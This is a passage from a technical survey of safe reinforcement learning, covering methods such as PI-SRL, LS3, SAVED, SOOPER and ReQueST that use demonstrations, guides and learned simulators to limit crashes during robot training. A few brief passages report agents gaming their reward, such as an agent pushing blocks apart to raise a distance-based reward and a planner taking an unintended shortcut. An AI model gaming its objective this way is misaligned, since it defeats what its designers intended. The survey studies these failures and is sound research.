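DDPGfD, which Vecerik and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to robot arms, whose motor commands vary continuously. A person demonstrates how to insert one object into another, and the demonstrations stay in the buffer alongside the robot's own attempts. The demonstrations help when the robot is rewarded only for a successful insertion, which it would almost never achieve by chance early in training.

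*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes RLPD, which draws half of every training batch from the earlier data and half from the agent's new experience. If a person provides 2,000 transitions and the agent then collects 100,000, sampling uniformly from one combined buffer would make each batch only about 2% human data, whereas RLPD keeps the share at 50%. RLPD also normalises the critic's internal activations, which limits how high the critic's estimates can rise for unfamiliar actions.

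RLPD does not train the policy before the first trial, so the earlier data speed up learning but do not make the agent's first actions safe. A robot may need other protection during early trials. HIL-SERL, a later system for physical robots, builds on RLPD and lets a person take over.

### Handing over from the end backwards

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) makes the handover gradual. An existing policy, the guide, begins every episode, and the learner finishes it. The guide may be a clone of a human or any other controller that can do part of the task. The procedure is as follows:

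1. The guide acts for most of the episode, and the learner takes only the last few steps.
2. The learner trains on the results until the two together reach a chosen level of performance.
3. The handover moves to an earlier step, so the learner controls more of the episode.
4. The process repeats until the learner controls the whole episode.

The 20-step key-lock chain from the previous section shows why this is fast. A random learner needs about a million attempts. If a guide takes the first 19 steps, the learner has only one choice to make. Once it has learned that choice, the guide takes only the first 18 steps, and so on. A learner that never repeats a failed action needs about 1.5 attempts per step, or about 30 in total.

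If every wrong action destroys the robot, however, the learner still loses about 10 robots, because its first guess is wrong at about half the steps. A systematic explorer with no guide would lose the same number. With the guide, the learner doesn't waste attempts getting back to the interesting part of the chain, but it still has to discover the bad actions there by taking them.

### Small changes around a safe baseline

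García and Fernández designed their method, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), to limit damage as well as training time. It begins with the cloned memory described above, then tries small variations on the stored actions. Its risk function depends only on the distance to the nearest stored state:

$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j)<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

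Here s_j is a stored state, d is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and θ is the limit of familiarity. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between one state and the next when the teacher performs the task. Training then works as follows:

1. If the risk is 0, the agent takes the stored action plus a small random change. The parameter σ sets the typical size of this change.
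2. If the risk is 1, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a familiar state.
3. After the episode, the agent discards the new experience unless the total reward was within 5% of the best so far.
4. From a good episode, it adds the teacher's actions in unfamiliar states to its memory. It replaces an old action with a changed one only if the result was better than the critic predicted.

In the main test, a simulated helicopter had to hover near a fixed point in wind for 6,000 steps. An episode ended in a crash if, for example, the helicopter drifted more than 20 metres away or tilted more than 30 degrees from its target orientation. The researchers ran each setting ten times, for 5,000 episodes per run.

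With σ at 0, 0.00009 or 0.0009, the helicopter never crashed. At 0.0009, the total reward was −180.1 million, or about −36,000 per episode, which is less than half the teacher's penalty of about 78,000. The agent achieved this without crashing in 50,000 episodes, which is strong evidence that some improvement is possible without catastrophe, at least in this simulator and with a teacher always available.

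At σ = 0.009, the total improved to −75.7 million, but the helicopter sometimes crashed. García and Fernández describe the number of crashes as low and show it only as a point on a graph. A rival method, which had won a 2009 helicopter-control competition, scored slightly better at −71.3 million but crashed significantly more often. Its crashes all came early in training, whereas PI-SRL's came later, so a test that ended after the early episodes would have missed PI-SRL's crashes.

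The trade-off between performance and safety is clearer in simulated parking. With the best-performing setting, the agent collided an average of 78.8 times in 500 trials, or about once every six trials. With the lower settings it had no collisions, but it performed little better than the teacher. The teacher drove the long way around an obstacle. The agent first found a shorter route that passed closer to the obstacle, then an even shorter one on the other side.

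The risk function measures unfamiliarity, which is only a rough guide to danger. García and Fernández acknowledge that the agent would often have accidents while exploring if its familiar region bordered a dangerous one. Their method for choosing σ also risks accidents. They advise starting with a very small value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is high, which could break a physical machine.

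In their follow-up, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández replaced the sudden jump in risk from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. The teacher acts with a probability equal to the estimated risk, so it sometimes takes over before the agent leaves familiar states. The method starts with an empty memory, so the teacher chooses most of the early actions. They report that this made early training safer than under PI-SRL.

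### How further training can undo caution

A policy that behaves well at handover may still fail later, for example if the machine itself changes. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the simulated car's steering, a policy that had previously parked without accidents collided repeatedly, even with σ set to 0.

The agent can also lose useful knowledge, because PI-SRL deletes the least-used actions when its memory is full. García and Fernández concede that this could remove valuable experience of unusual situations. For example, a helicopter rarely needs an emergency manoeuvre when it flies well, so the agent becomes more likely to delete the manoeuvre as its ordinary flying improves.

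PI-SRL's rule against learning from bad episodes helps preserve the policy. When learning started from a near-optimal policy with the high noise setting, performance did not get worse. Starting from a poor policy caused more crashes, although the agent still learned to fly well. The rule does not protect the helicopter, because the agent discards a bad episode only after it has happened.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, tested the problem more directly. They trained agents to move around a simulated area safely, with a reward for exploring, then gave them a new reward for reaching a goal. With two standard algorithms for constrained problems, starting from the safe policy did not keep later training safe, and in some cases seemed to make it less safe. A new reward leads the agent along new paths, where what it learned before may no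 longer work and its critic's estimates may be wrong.

More recent work has looked for ways to keep what the agent learned before the handover. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the forgetting to the critic. Its estimates can suddenly become badly wrong when the agent's own experience differs from the earlier data, and the resulting updates damage the policy. The paper proposes a short warm-up, in which the agent uses its unchanged starting policy to collect a small amount of new data before learning resumes. This should make the first updates more reliable, but the warm-up is only as safe as the starting policy.

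*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cloned policy fixed, so training cannot erase it, and trains a second, smaller policy to correct its actions. This resembles PI-SRL's small changes around a baseline. The researchers used the method to train a physical humanoid robot with dexterous hands. However, even a small correction can cause a large accident near a dangerous boundary, and the method has no teacher to take over. Both works aim mainly at better and faster learning, so they do not show that fine-tuning avoids catastrophes.

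### Whether the guide has to be human

In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández explain that they used automatic controllers as teachers instead of humans because the agent may need an answer every few seconds for hours. Such a controller has to exist already, though, and for many tasks nobody has written one.

Yang and colleagues trained their guide by reinforcement learning. Their method, SaGui, has three steps:

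1. A guide learns in a simulator or other controlled environment where unsafe actions are acceptable. It receives costs for unsafe actions and a reward for moving around, but does not know what the eventual task will be.
2. A second agent, the student, begins the real task. It receives extra reward for choosing actions that the guide would probably choose, and this extra reward shrinks as the student becomes safer.
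3. The student starts each episode. If it incurs a safety cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.

In tests on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs of each, SaGui stayed within the safety limit throughout training on the target tasks, while two algorithms that learned from scratch exceeded it early on. The only other method that stayed within the limit used an expert already trained on the target task. That method's final policy was unsafe without the expert's interventions, whereas SaGui's student could act safely on its own.

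The student also had to collect some of the data. Training was safe when the guide collected all of it, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. When the student collected all the data, it learned such a policy but exceeded the safety limit early in training. Gradually reducing the guide's share on a fixed schedule also failed to keep training safe in the harder tasks, so when the student takes over needs to depend on how it is doing.

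These results suggest that a human is not essential if safe behavior is already available from another source. In SaGui, the guide learns to stay safe by making mistakes in a controlled environment. Yang and colleagues leave those mistakes and the guide's training time out of their results. They argue that one guide can help with many tasks, so its training would not have to be repeated for each. They also assume that the controlled environment has the same dangers as the real one, and warn that the guide may not help otherwise.

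SaGui also uses the weaker safety standard of a constrained Markov decision process, which limits only the expected cost and so allows a few unsafe actions. The guide takes over only after the student has incurred a cost. That is reasonable if the cost represents brushing against a vase, but too late if it represents driving off a cliff.

### Which studies counted failures

The studies measured very different things:

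| Method | What controlled the machine before or alongside the learner | What the researchers measured during training |
|---|---|---|
| Smart and Kaelbling | A person or a steering program, on a physical robot | Steps to the goal and successful test runs; no count of training collisions |
| DQfD, DDPGfD, RLPD | Demonstrators or other sources of earlier data | Mainly speed of learning and task performance |
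| Jump-Start RL | An existing guide policy | Mainly speed of learning and task performance |
| PI-SRL | An automatic controller, in simulation | Crashes, collisions and other failures, as well as reward |
| SaGui | A trained guide, in simulation | Safety costs and reward, excluding the guide's own training |

The two methods with the best safety records, PI-SRL and SaGui, used software guides in simulation. Smart and Kaelbling had a person drive a physical robot, but did not count its collisions. A person may be a better guide than an automatic controller in an unexpected situation, or a worse one after several hours of answering every few seconds. These experiments tested neither possibility.

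## Limiting exploration to a region learned from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also limit where an agent explores. PI-SRL handed control to a teacher whenever the agent strayed too far from its recorded states. Later methods let the agent leave the recorded states as long as it can predict a way back.

The agent must be able to return to a *safe set*, the states from which it can probably finish the task without violating a constraint. It builds the first version of this set from successful demonstrations. If a demonstrator has finished the task from some state, the agent probably can too, which makes that state a sensible place to return to after trying something new.

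### Planning a way back

Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, state the agent's problem as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(\text{violation within }T\text{ steps})\le\delta .$$

Here T is the length of an attempt, and the designer accepts a risk δ of a violation in each attempt. The reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy is the fastest one that respects the limit. Even a small δ does not rule out catastrophe, because the risk accumulates over many attempts.

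The agent cannot calculate this probability exactly, because it does not know how the environment works. Instead, it learns several models from the recordings:

- A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action.
- A *violation predictor* estimates how likely a state is to break a constraint. It learns from labelled examples of violations and from ordinary states.
- A *safe-set classifier* estimates how likely a state is to belong to the safe set. It learns to tell states in successful attempts from states in failed ones.
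- A critic estimates the return that the agent can expect after the end of a plan.

The agent then makes a new plan at every step:

1. It proposes many short sequences of actions and simulates each one several times with the dynamics model.
2. It discards any sequence whose predicted chance of a violation exceeds δ, and any that is unlikely to end in the safe set.
3. It chooses the remaining sequence with the highest predicted return, takes only the first action, and plans again.

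Suppose the demonstrations show a robot taking a long route around an obstacle. The agent may plan to cut a corner if it expects to rejoin the demonstrated route by the end of the plan. If the whole attempt succeeds, the agent adds the states along the shortcut to the safe set and can cut the corner more closely on the next attempt. The agent can therefore improve on its demonstrator in small steps.

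However, the agent only predicts that it can return to the safe set, and its dynamics model is least reliable in unfamiliar states. Earlier work in control theory by Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli guaranteed that a controller of this kind would keep completing its task, but only if the engineer already knew the dynamics. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees don't hold when the safe set is a learned approximation.

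### Tying knots and pushing blocks

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) combines a safe set with a learned dynamics model. SAVED treats a state as safe if it lies within a fixed distance of any state from an earlier successful attempt. PI-SRL uses a similar test, but SAVED applies it only to the last state of a plan. The designer also writes a rule that checks whether a state breaks a constraint, for example by overlapping an obstacle, so SAVED does not need examples of violations.

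SAVED's dynamics model consists of five neural networks. Their predictions tend to diverge where data are scarce, so the simulated runs of a plan spread out and more of them hit something. In the simulated obstacle tasks, the planner rejected a plan if even one of its simulated runs broke a constraint.

SAVED started with 50 or 100 demonstrations on each of four simulated navigation tasks, three of which had obstacles. It never broke a constraint in the first 100 attempts of any run, which amounts to about 900 attempts without a collision over three runs of each obstacle task. SAVED also succeeded more often than every other reinforcement learning method that received the same reward. Behaviour cloning sometimes succeeded more often than SAVED, but it did not improve on the demonstrations.

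Thananjeyan and colleagues then tested SAVED on a da Vinci surgical robot, where one arm had to learn to wrap a thread around the other arm to tie a knot while staying within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. Because this was difficult, the researchers let the planner keep a plan if up to 20% of its simulated runs broke the constraint. The robot succeeded in over 75% of its 50 training attempts, which took about an hour, while two other methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking about 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

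The arm occasionally broke the constraint during training, but this only meant leaving a narrow tube around a known path, which is much less serious than damaging the robot. The researchers also capped each movement at 1 cm. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn quickly on delicate hardware, but not that it can prevent a catastrophe when it allows plans with a 20% predicted risk.

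The safe set also doesn't capture how the demonstrator wanted the task done. In another test, the same robot had to trace a figure 8. SAVED found a shortcut to the goal where the path crosses itself, so the researchers split the figure into two parts and trained on each separately.

SAVED's distance test works only when fairly few numbers describe the state. LS3 ("Latent Space Safe Sets") extends the approach to camera images. It compresses each image into 32 numbers and uses a trained classifier instead of measuring distances. It also learns from examples to recognise violations, because the predicted future states may lack the detail that a written rule would need.

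In a simple simulated navigation task, LS3 succeeded in 98.8% of its training attempts and broke the constraint in 0.5%. Two other tasks were harder. In one, a simulated arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone. In the other, a robot had to push three blocks forward without knocking them off the table. The rates in the table below are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
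|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 87.0% | 10.2% | 64.8% | 10.7% |
| LS3 without the safe set | 73.6% | 24.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
| Standard method started from demonstrations | 50.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% | 3.3% |
| The same with a learned recovery policy | 47.3% | 14.2% | 46.6% | 5.4% |

The safe set more than halved violations in the reaching task. In the pushing task, it greatly improved the success rate but made little difference to violations. Being in the safe set is therefore better evidence that an agent can finish the task than that it will avoid every accident.

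LS3 also broke the pushing constraint about three times as often as the standard method. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the less successful methods spent less time near the dangerous states. This probably accounts for part of the difference, but the standard method also achieved about 13 successes per violation, compared with 6 for LS3. At LS3's rate, an agent would break the constraint about 27 times in 250 attempts, which is far too often if it cannot recover once a block is on the floor.

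Wilcox and colleagues also tested LS3 on a physical da Vinci robot, which had to guide a cable past an obstacle without letting the cable or the arm touch the obstacle. LS3 soon completed the task faster than the demonstrations did. It broke the constraint less often than two comparison methods, neither of which learned the task.

### A separate policy for getting out of trouble

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. Before starting the task, the agent learns from earlier data which regions are likely to lead to a violation. A *task policy* then optimizes only for reward, and a *recovery policy* takes over when a violation becomes likely. Because the two are trained separately, the task policy does not have to balance speed against safety in every decision.

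The researchers tested this design in six simulated environments and on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They report that it traded off successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. These ratios do not show how many violations occurred, since a method can improve its ratio by succeeding more often with the same number of violations.

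The last row of the table gives absolute figures from Wilcox and colleagues, who added this recovery method to the standard learner. Violations hardly changed in the reaching task but rose from 3.3% to 5.4% in the pushing task, although the success rate there rose slightly too. A recovery policy can fail because it detects the danger too late or because no available action can prevent the accident, as when a cube is already sliding out of an arm's reach.

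### Scripts in place of people

The experiments provide little evidence about how well people can mark out a safe region. In SAVED's navigation tasks, the demonstrations came from a program that followed a deliberately inefficient path with random noise added. A hand-tuned controller supplied the demonstrations for a simulated lifting task, and an already trained agent supplied those for a reaching task. One caption calls the knot-tying examples "human demonstrations", but according to the methods section, the researchers coded them by hand.

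Wilcox and colleagues describe the demonstrator for LS3 only as a "suboptimal supervisor". Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* that both LS3 and SAVED used hand-designed controllers. They say the demonstrations for this whole group of methods, including *Recovery RL*, came from either such controllers or users.

A person's demonstrations tend to vary more than a script's, as in Smart and Kaelbling's corridor experiment, so they might produce a wider safe set. But recording 100 human demonstrations would take far more labour than running a script 100 times.

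### When the safe set shrinks

Quessy and colleagues investigated how many demonstrations this approach needs. Their planner followed LS3 and accepted a predicted violation probability of up to 20% at each step of a plan. They used three simulated navigation tasks with camera images:

- In the first, the agent steered around a block by choosing its velocity.
- In the second, it also chose its velocity, but had to pass through a narrow channel between two chambers.
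- In the third, it steered around a block by choosing its acceleration, and could not observe its own velocity.

The agent failed completely with fewer than 125 demonstrations in the block task with velocity control, and with fewer than 50 in the channel task. It never learned a reliable policy with acceleration control, however many demonstrations it received.

An agent with few demonstrations starts with a weak policy and often misses the goal. The states from these failed attempts enter the training data as examples from outside the safe set, which shrinks the set. Fewer plans then lead back into it, so the agent has fewer chances to succeed and enlarge it again. After 50 updates, this cycle had left the safe set practically empty, and the agent stayed where it started.

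The number of demonstrations matters because it can change how a classifier rates a position even when the position's actual safety stays the same. Suppose every attempt begins in the same place, and the agent fails 50 times. With 25 successful demonstrations, only a third of the attempts from that starting position have succeeded, so a simple classifier would rate it as probably unsafe. With 125 demonstrations, the share is 71%, and the classifier would rate it as probably safe.

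Wilcox and colleagues anticipated this bias. Their classifier gives a state partial credit if it leads to a safe state, even if the attempt later fails. In the version that Quessy and colleagues used, each step back multiplies the credit by 0.3. A state two steps before a perfectly safe one therefore gets only 0.09, so the credit does little to correct the bias for positions at the start of a long route.

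Quessy and colleagues proposed a remedy called *optimistic forgetting*. After every 25 episodes, the agent deletes those episodes from the replay buffer if its scaled return is below their chosen threshold of 0.5. In the example above, this would remove the 50 failures and leave the 25 successes, so the starting position would count as safe again.

With this change, the agent learned the block task with velocity control from as few as 25 demonstrations, instead of 125. It also learned to reach the goal with acceleration control, using 125 demonstrations. The safe set grew during training instead of disappearing as it had before.

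Optimistic forgetting deletes failed episodes whether the agent failed because its policy was still poor or because it hit the block, so some of the deleted episodes may contain evidence of real danger. The violation predictor then loses the new examples of collisions and must rely more on the original data. The agent may also continue to treat a state as safe after failing from it many times. PI-SRL also discards bad episodes, but it has a teacher that can take over in unfamiliar states.

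Quessy and colleagues report the return during training but not the number of collisions, so their results do not show whether forgetting made exploration more dangerous. This omission is important because the original agent had become very safe by not moving, and a designer who wants to get it moving again needs to know how many collisions that will cause.

### Where the examples of violations come from

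A violation predictor needs examples of violations, but a careful driver's demonstrations contain no crashes. Better demonstrators therefore provide less information about where danger begins. A classifier trained only on safe examples could label every state safe without making an error on its training data.

SAVED avoids this problem by having the designer specify which states are forbidden. This is easy for an obstacle with known coordinates, but much harder if the robot must recognise from a camera image that a cable is about to snag.

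Another solution is to cause violations on purpose, in conditions where they do no harm. In the simulated block task, Quessy and colleagues wrote a script that moved the agent towards a random point for 15 steps and then drove it straight at the centre of the block. Wilcox and colleagues suggest using runs of other policies or collecting violations under human supervision. This is practical for a block that a person can push off a table and put back, but a pilot could not safely demonstrate 100 helicopter crashes. Crashes could be staged at low speed or in a simulator, but they may not look like real ones.

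Quessy and colleagues also tried generating the examples automatically. An agent practised for 4 million steps in the simulated block task, learning four distinct ways of moving. The researchers then selected 100 runs that reached the goal and 100 that hit the block. An agent trained on these runs initially learned more slowly than one trained on scripted runs, but it eventually had a larger safe set because its data were more varied. The method still requires collisions, so it is suitable only for tasks that already have an adequate simulator.

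Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, try to make better use of the few violations that demonstrations do contain. Their agent learns *skills*, short sequences of actions that it can choose as a unit. If a violation occurs before a skill finishes, they label that skill in that starting state as a dangerous example. They leave every other example unlabelled, because an action that caused no immediate accident may still have brought the agent close to one.

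The predictor then learns by minimising

$$L=\lambda L_1(D_p)+\max\left(-\xi,\ L_0(D_u)-\lambda L_0(D_p)\right).$$

D_p contains the known dangerous examples, and D_u contains the unlabelled ones. L_1 is the penalty for failing to rate examples as dangerous, and L_0 is the penalty for failing to rate them as safe. λ is the estimated share of dangerous examples overall, and ξ is a small tolerance that helps prevent overfitting.

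If the predictor minimised L_0(D_u) alone, it would learn to classify every unlabelled example as safe, including the dangerous ones. The subtraction corrects for those dangerous examples without identifying them. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and λ = 0.05, for instance, it corrects for about 50.

Before acting, the agent samples several skills, keeps those with the lowest predicted risk, samples similar ones, and repeats. Zhang and Guo report that this outperformed three earlier methods, including *Recovery RL*, on simulated robots. However, the correction works only if the known dangerous examples resemble the hidden ones. It also needs some violations in the data, so it cannot help if all the data came from a perfectly careful demonstrator.

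A more cautious approach applies pessimism to safety as well as reward, and treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. The agent then needs no examples of violations, but it does need a way to find out which unfamiliar states are harmless.

### Expanding the region

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines this pessimism with a cautious policy that the agent can fall back on. The paper's method, SOOPER, gets this policy from a simulator or previously recorded data. The policy may perform poorly, but it must satisfy the safety limit.

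SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It adds a penalty for this uncertainty to the predicted safety cost. At step t, the agent may take its preferred action a_t only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far, and d is the budget for the episode. Q_c is the pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then hands control to the cautious policy. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2. The agent may proceed if the estimate is 2.5. If unfamiliar surroundings raise the estimate to 3.5, the cautious policy takes control.

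The agent does most of its experimenting inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This encourages the agent to find routes that perform better without triggering a takeover. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

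When the agent follows such a route in the real environment, it collects data near the edge of what it knows. The networks' predictions for those states then differ less, which lowers the uncertainty penalty. Actions that previously exceeded the budget become acceptable, and the permitted region grows.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the safety limit and the agent's performance approaches the best possible under that limit. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and that the environment changes smoothly from one state to the next. The limit applies only to the expected total cost, as in other constrained Markov decision processes. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets and guarantees about particular states to future work, though both would matter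 for a robot that could destroy itself.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training, even though the cautious policies had learned under different dynamics. SOOPER was also tested on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres while making 60 decisions per second. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward while staying within the safety limit. This is strong evidence that an agent can expand its safe region on a fast physical machine, although the test used no human demonstrations.

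An agent that keeps learning while it operates can change its behaviour unexpectedly. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) therefore train each policy entirely in a simulator and keep it fixed in the real environment. Designers can test each policy thoroughly before releasing it. The policy has to collect useful data at the edge of the familiar region, and the designers can use this data to improve the simulator before training the next policy.

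The simplest way to attract a policy to the edge is to reward it for being there, but the policy then tends to "park" in one spot and collect the same data repeatedly. Roknilamouki and colleagues instead reward movement. Their bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$\alpha(s)\,\nabla U(s)\cdot(s'-s)+\beta(s)\,W\nabla U(s)\cdot(s'-s).$$

U(s) measures the uncertainty in a state, and its gradient ∇U(s) points towards greater uncertainty. The designer chooses a moderate target level. The first term draws the agent outwards when uncertainty is below that level, where α is positive, and back when it is above, where α is negative. The matrix W rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the edge, and β makes this reward strongest at the target level.

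The agent needs the second term because the first does not reward travelling along a line of equal uncertainty. In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, an agent with both terms circled the uncertain region and rarely made unsafe moves. When the task also included a goal, the agent explored the edge early in each episode and then headed for the goal before time ran out. An agent with a simple reward for being near the edge stayed in one small area.

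In this test, the researchers specified the map of uncertainty themselves, so the agent did not have the harder task of estimating where its knowledge was unreliable. The geometry also becomes more complicated beyond two dimensions. An agent can follow the edge of a flat region in only two directions, but the edge of a higher-dimensional region is a surface with many directions to follow. Roknilamouki and colleagues warn that the agent might circle one narrow loop and leave the rest unexplored. This is a serious limitation for robot arms, since the joint angles alone of a seven-jointed arm have seven dimensions.

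## Learning a simulator from safe human trajectories

To expand its safe region on a real machine, an agent has to visit the edge of what it knows. In a simulator, it could make dangerous mistakes, such as driving off a cliff, as often as it needed to. Engineers have written good simulators for some machines, but many tasks have none. For those tasks, the agent can learn a simulator from recordings of people exploring the environment safely.

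Researchers call such a simulator a *world model*. Abbeel and Ng's agent also learned a model of its environment, but it corrected that model through trials on the real machine. Here, the agent is supposed to make its mistakes inside the model. The simulator predicts only what will happen, so a person still has to judge which predicted events are bad.

### Labelling events that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It has five steps:

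1. The designer collects recordings from the environment and trains a dynamics model on them.
2. The system uses this model to generate imagined trajectories, choosing those whose labels should be most informative.
3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The system trains a *reward model* to predict the labels, then returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
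5. The agent starts work in the real environment. It simulates possible action sequences with the dynamics model, scores them with the reward model and follows the best one.

The person can therefore see what the reward model has learned before the agent acts on it. In the original experiments, however, the data in step 1 came from random policies, which can crash, rather than from safe human recordings. Reddy and colleagues suggest careful expert demonstrations as an alternative. They also point out that one dynamics model can serve many tasks, so any crashes during data collection would not have to be repeated for each task.

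The reward model scores a move from state s to state s′ by action a as

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\sum_{c}p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c .$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the person would choose label c, and R_c is a fixed reward for that label. In one test, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent would choose a neutral step, which scores 0, over it.

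To choose a trajectory τ for labelling, the system solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\ \left[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\right].$$

J measures how useful the trajectory would be, and p(τ) is its probability under the learned model. A high λ keeps trajectories realistic, while a low one allows events that would rarely or never occur. The system generates a separate trajectory for each of four versions of J:

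- *Uncertainty* favours trajectories on which several reward models disagree.
- *High predicted reward* finds behaviour that the reward model may be overrating, before an agent can exploit the mistake.
- *Low predicted reward* gives the person more unsafe states to label, since ordinary runs contain few.
- *Novelty* favours trajectories unlike those already labelled.

The most important criterion varies by task. In a simulated car-racing game, omitting the low-reward trajectories hurt performance most, because the person then saw too few examples of the car leaving the road.

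### A trap in the opposite corner

The clearest safety result comes from a simple navigation task in which the agent moved around a square and had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training, the agent always started in the corner far from the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. A program with access to the correct labels replaced the human.

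ReQueST's reward model recognised all of the unsafe test states, although the agent had visited none of them in training. The agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two baselines that were trained on labels only for states from real runs in the training environment. One baseline followed the current reward model and the other acted at random. Neither recognised any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

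Each query in this task asked for the label of a single step. The two baselines failed at every number of queries tested, because their queries almost never reached the trap. A third baseline, which queried random positions anywhere in the square, also learned but needed more queries than ReQueST. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to query places the agent had not been, and the four criteria then reduced labelling somewhat.

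The result shows that a person can teach an agent about danger without the agent experiencing it, but it is not evidence that a learned simulator can represent danger correctly, because the researchers wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand. They also set λ to 0, so a query could jump straight from the starting corner into the trap. When they tested the agents from the original starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

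### Collecting apples beside a cliff

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a simulator learned from camera images. The agent moved around a simulated three-dimensional arena with three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

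Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena by keyboard, producing about 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds. They were told to explore widely without falling off, and not simply to collect apples. A neural network then learned to predict the next images from past images and actions.

Labelling took another 10 hours. Contractors watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 showed behaviour that the reward model scored as very good or very bad. With simple labels like those in the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

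In the real arena, the agent simulated 128 action sequences of 100 steps each, followed the best one for 50 steps, then planned again. The researchers compared the agent with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward and a penalty for falling.

| | ReQueST | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of falls during training | Contractors' mistakes while exploring | The agent's own exploration |
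| Falls during training | 3 to 20 times fewer than R2D2 | More than 900 even in the best case |
| Apples eaten, out of three | About two | Three |

The agent therefore missed about a third of the available apples, but there were far fewer falls. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened under human control, and Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent them. They expect more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. But even a twentyfold reduction from 900 falls would leave 45, and a fall would wreck a real machine whether a human or an agent was controlling it.

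The count also leaves out any accidents that happened while tuning the reward model. The researchers chose some of the model's settings by testing the resulting agents in the target arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application. They would have preferred to test them in the learned simulator, but it was not accurate enough.

In a second version of the task, the distance between two blocks indicated the reward. The standard agent learned to get a high reward by pushing the blocks apart, without eating apples. ReQueST, which learned its reward from people, was the only method that could do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

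### Why a safe recording can be enough, or not

The simulator had learned from some real falls caused by the contractors' mistakes. To find out whether it needed them, Rahtz and colleagues removed every run that contained an unsafe state, retrained the simulator and collected new labels. The agent's safety in the test did not change significantly.

This is encouraging, but the remaining runs still included views of the arena near the edge. Contractors gave the lowest score for being too close to the edge, so the agent could learn to turn back even if the simulator never predicted a fall correctly. Rahtz and colleagues accept that the method depends partly on such warning states. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has almost no warning states, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups, which would help only if the simulator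 generalised from plastic to porcelain.

The simulator also made mistakes in familiar situations. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If a block was out of sight at the start of an episode, the simulator could place it anywhere, so the researchers started the agent where it could see the blocks. Similar errors in predicting a cliff edge could hide the danger.

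More realistic video does not necessarily solve the problem. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, a robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed, but the model generated a convincing video of the carton rising cleanly. This tendency to predict success when an action fails is called *optimism bias*.

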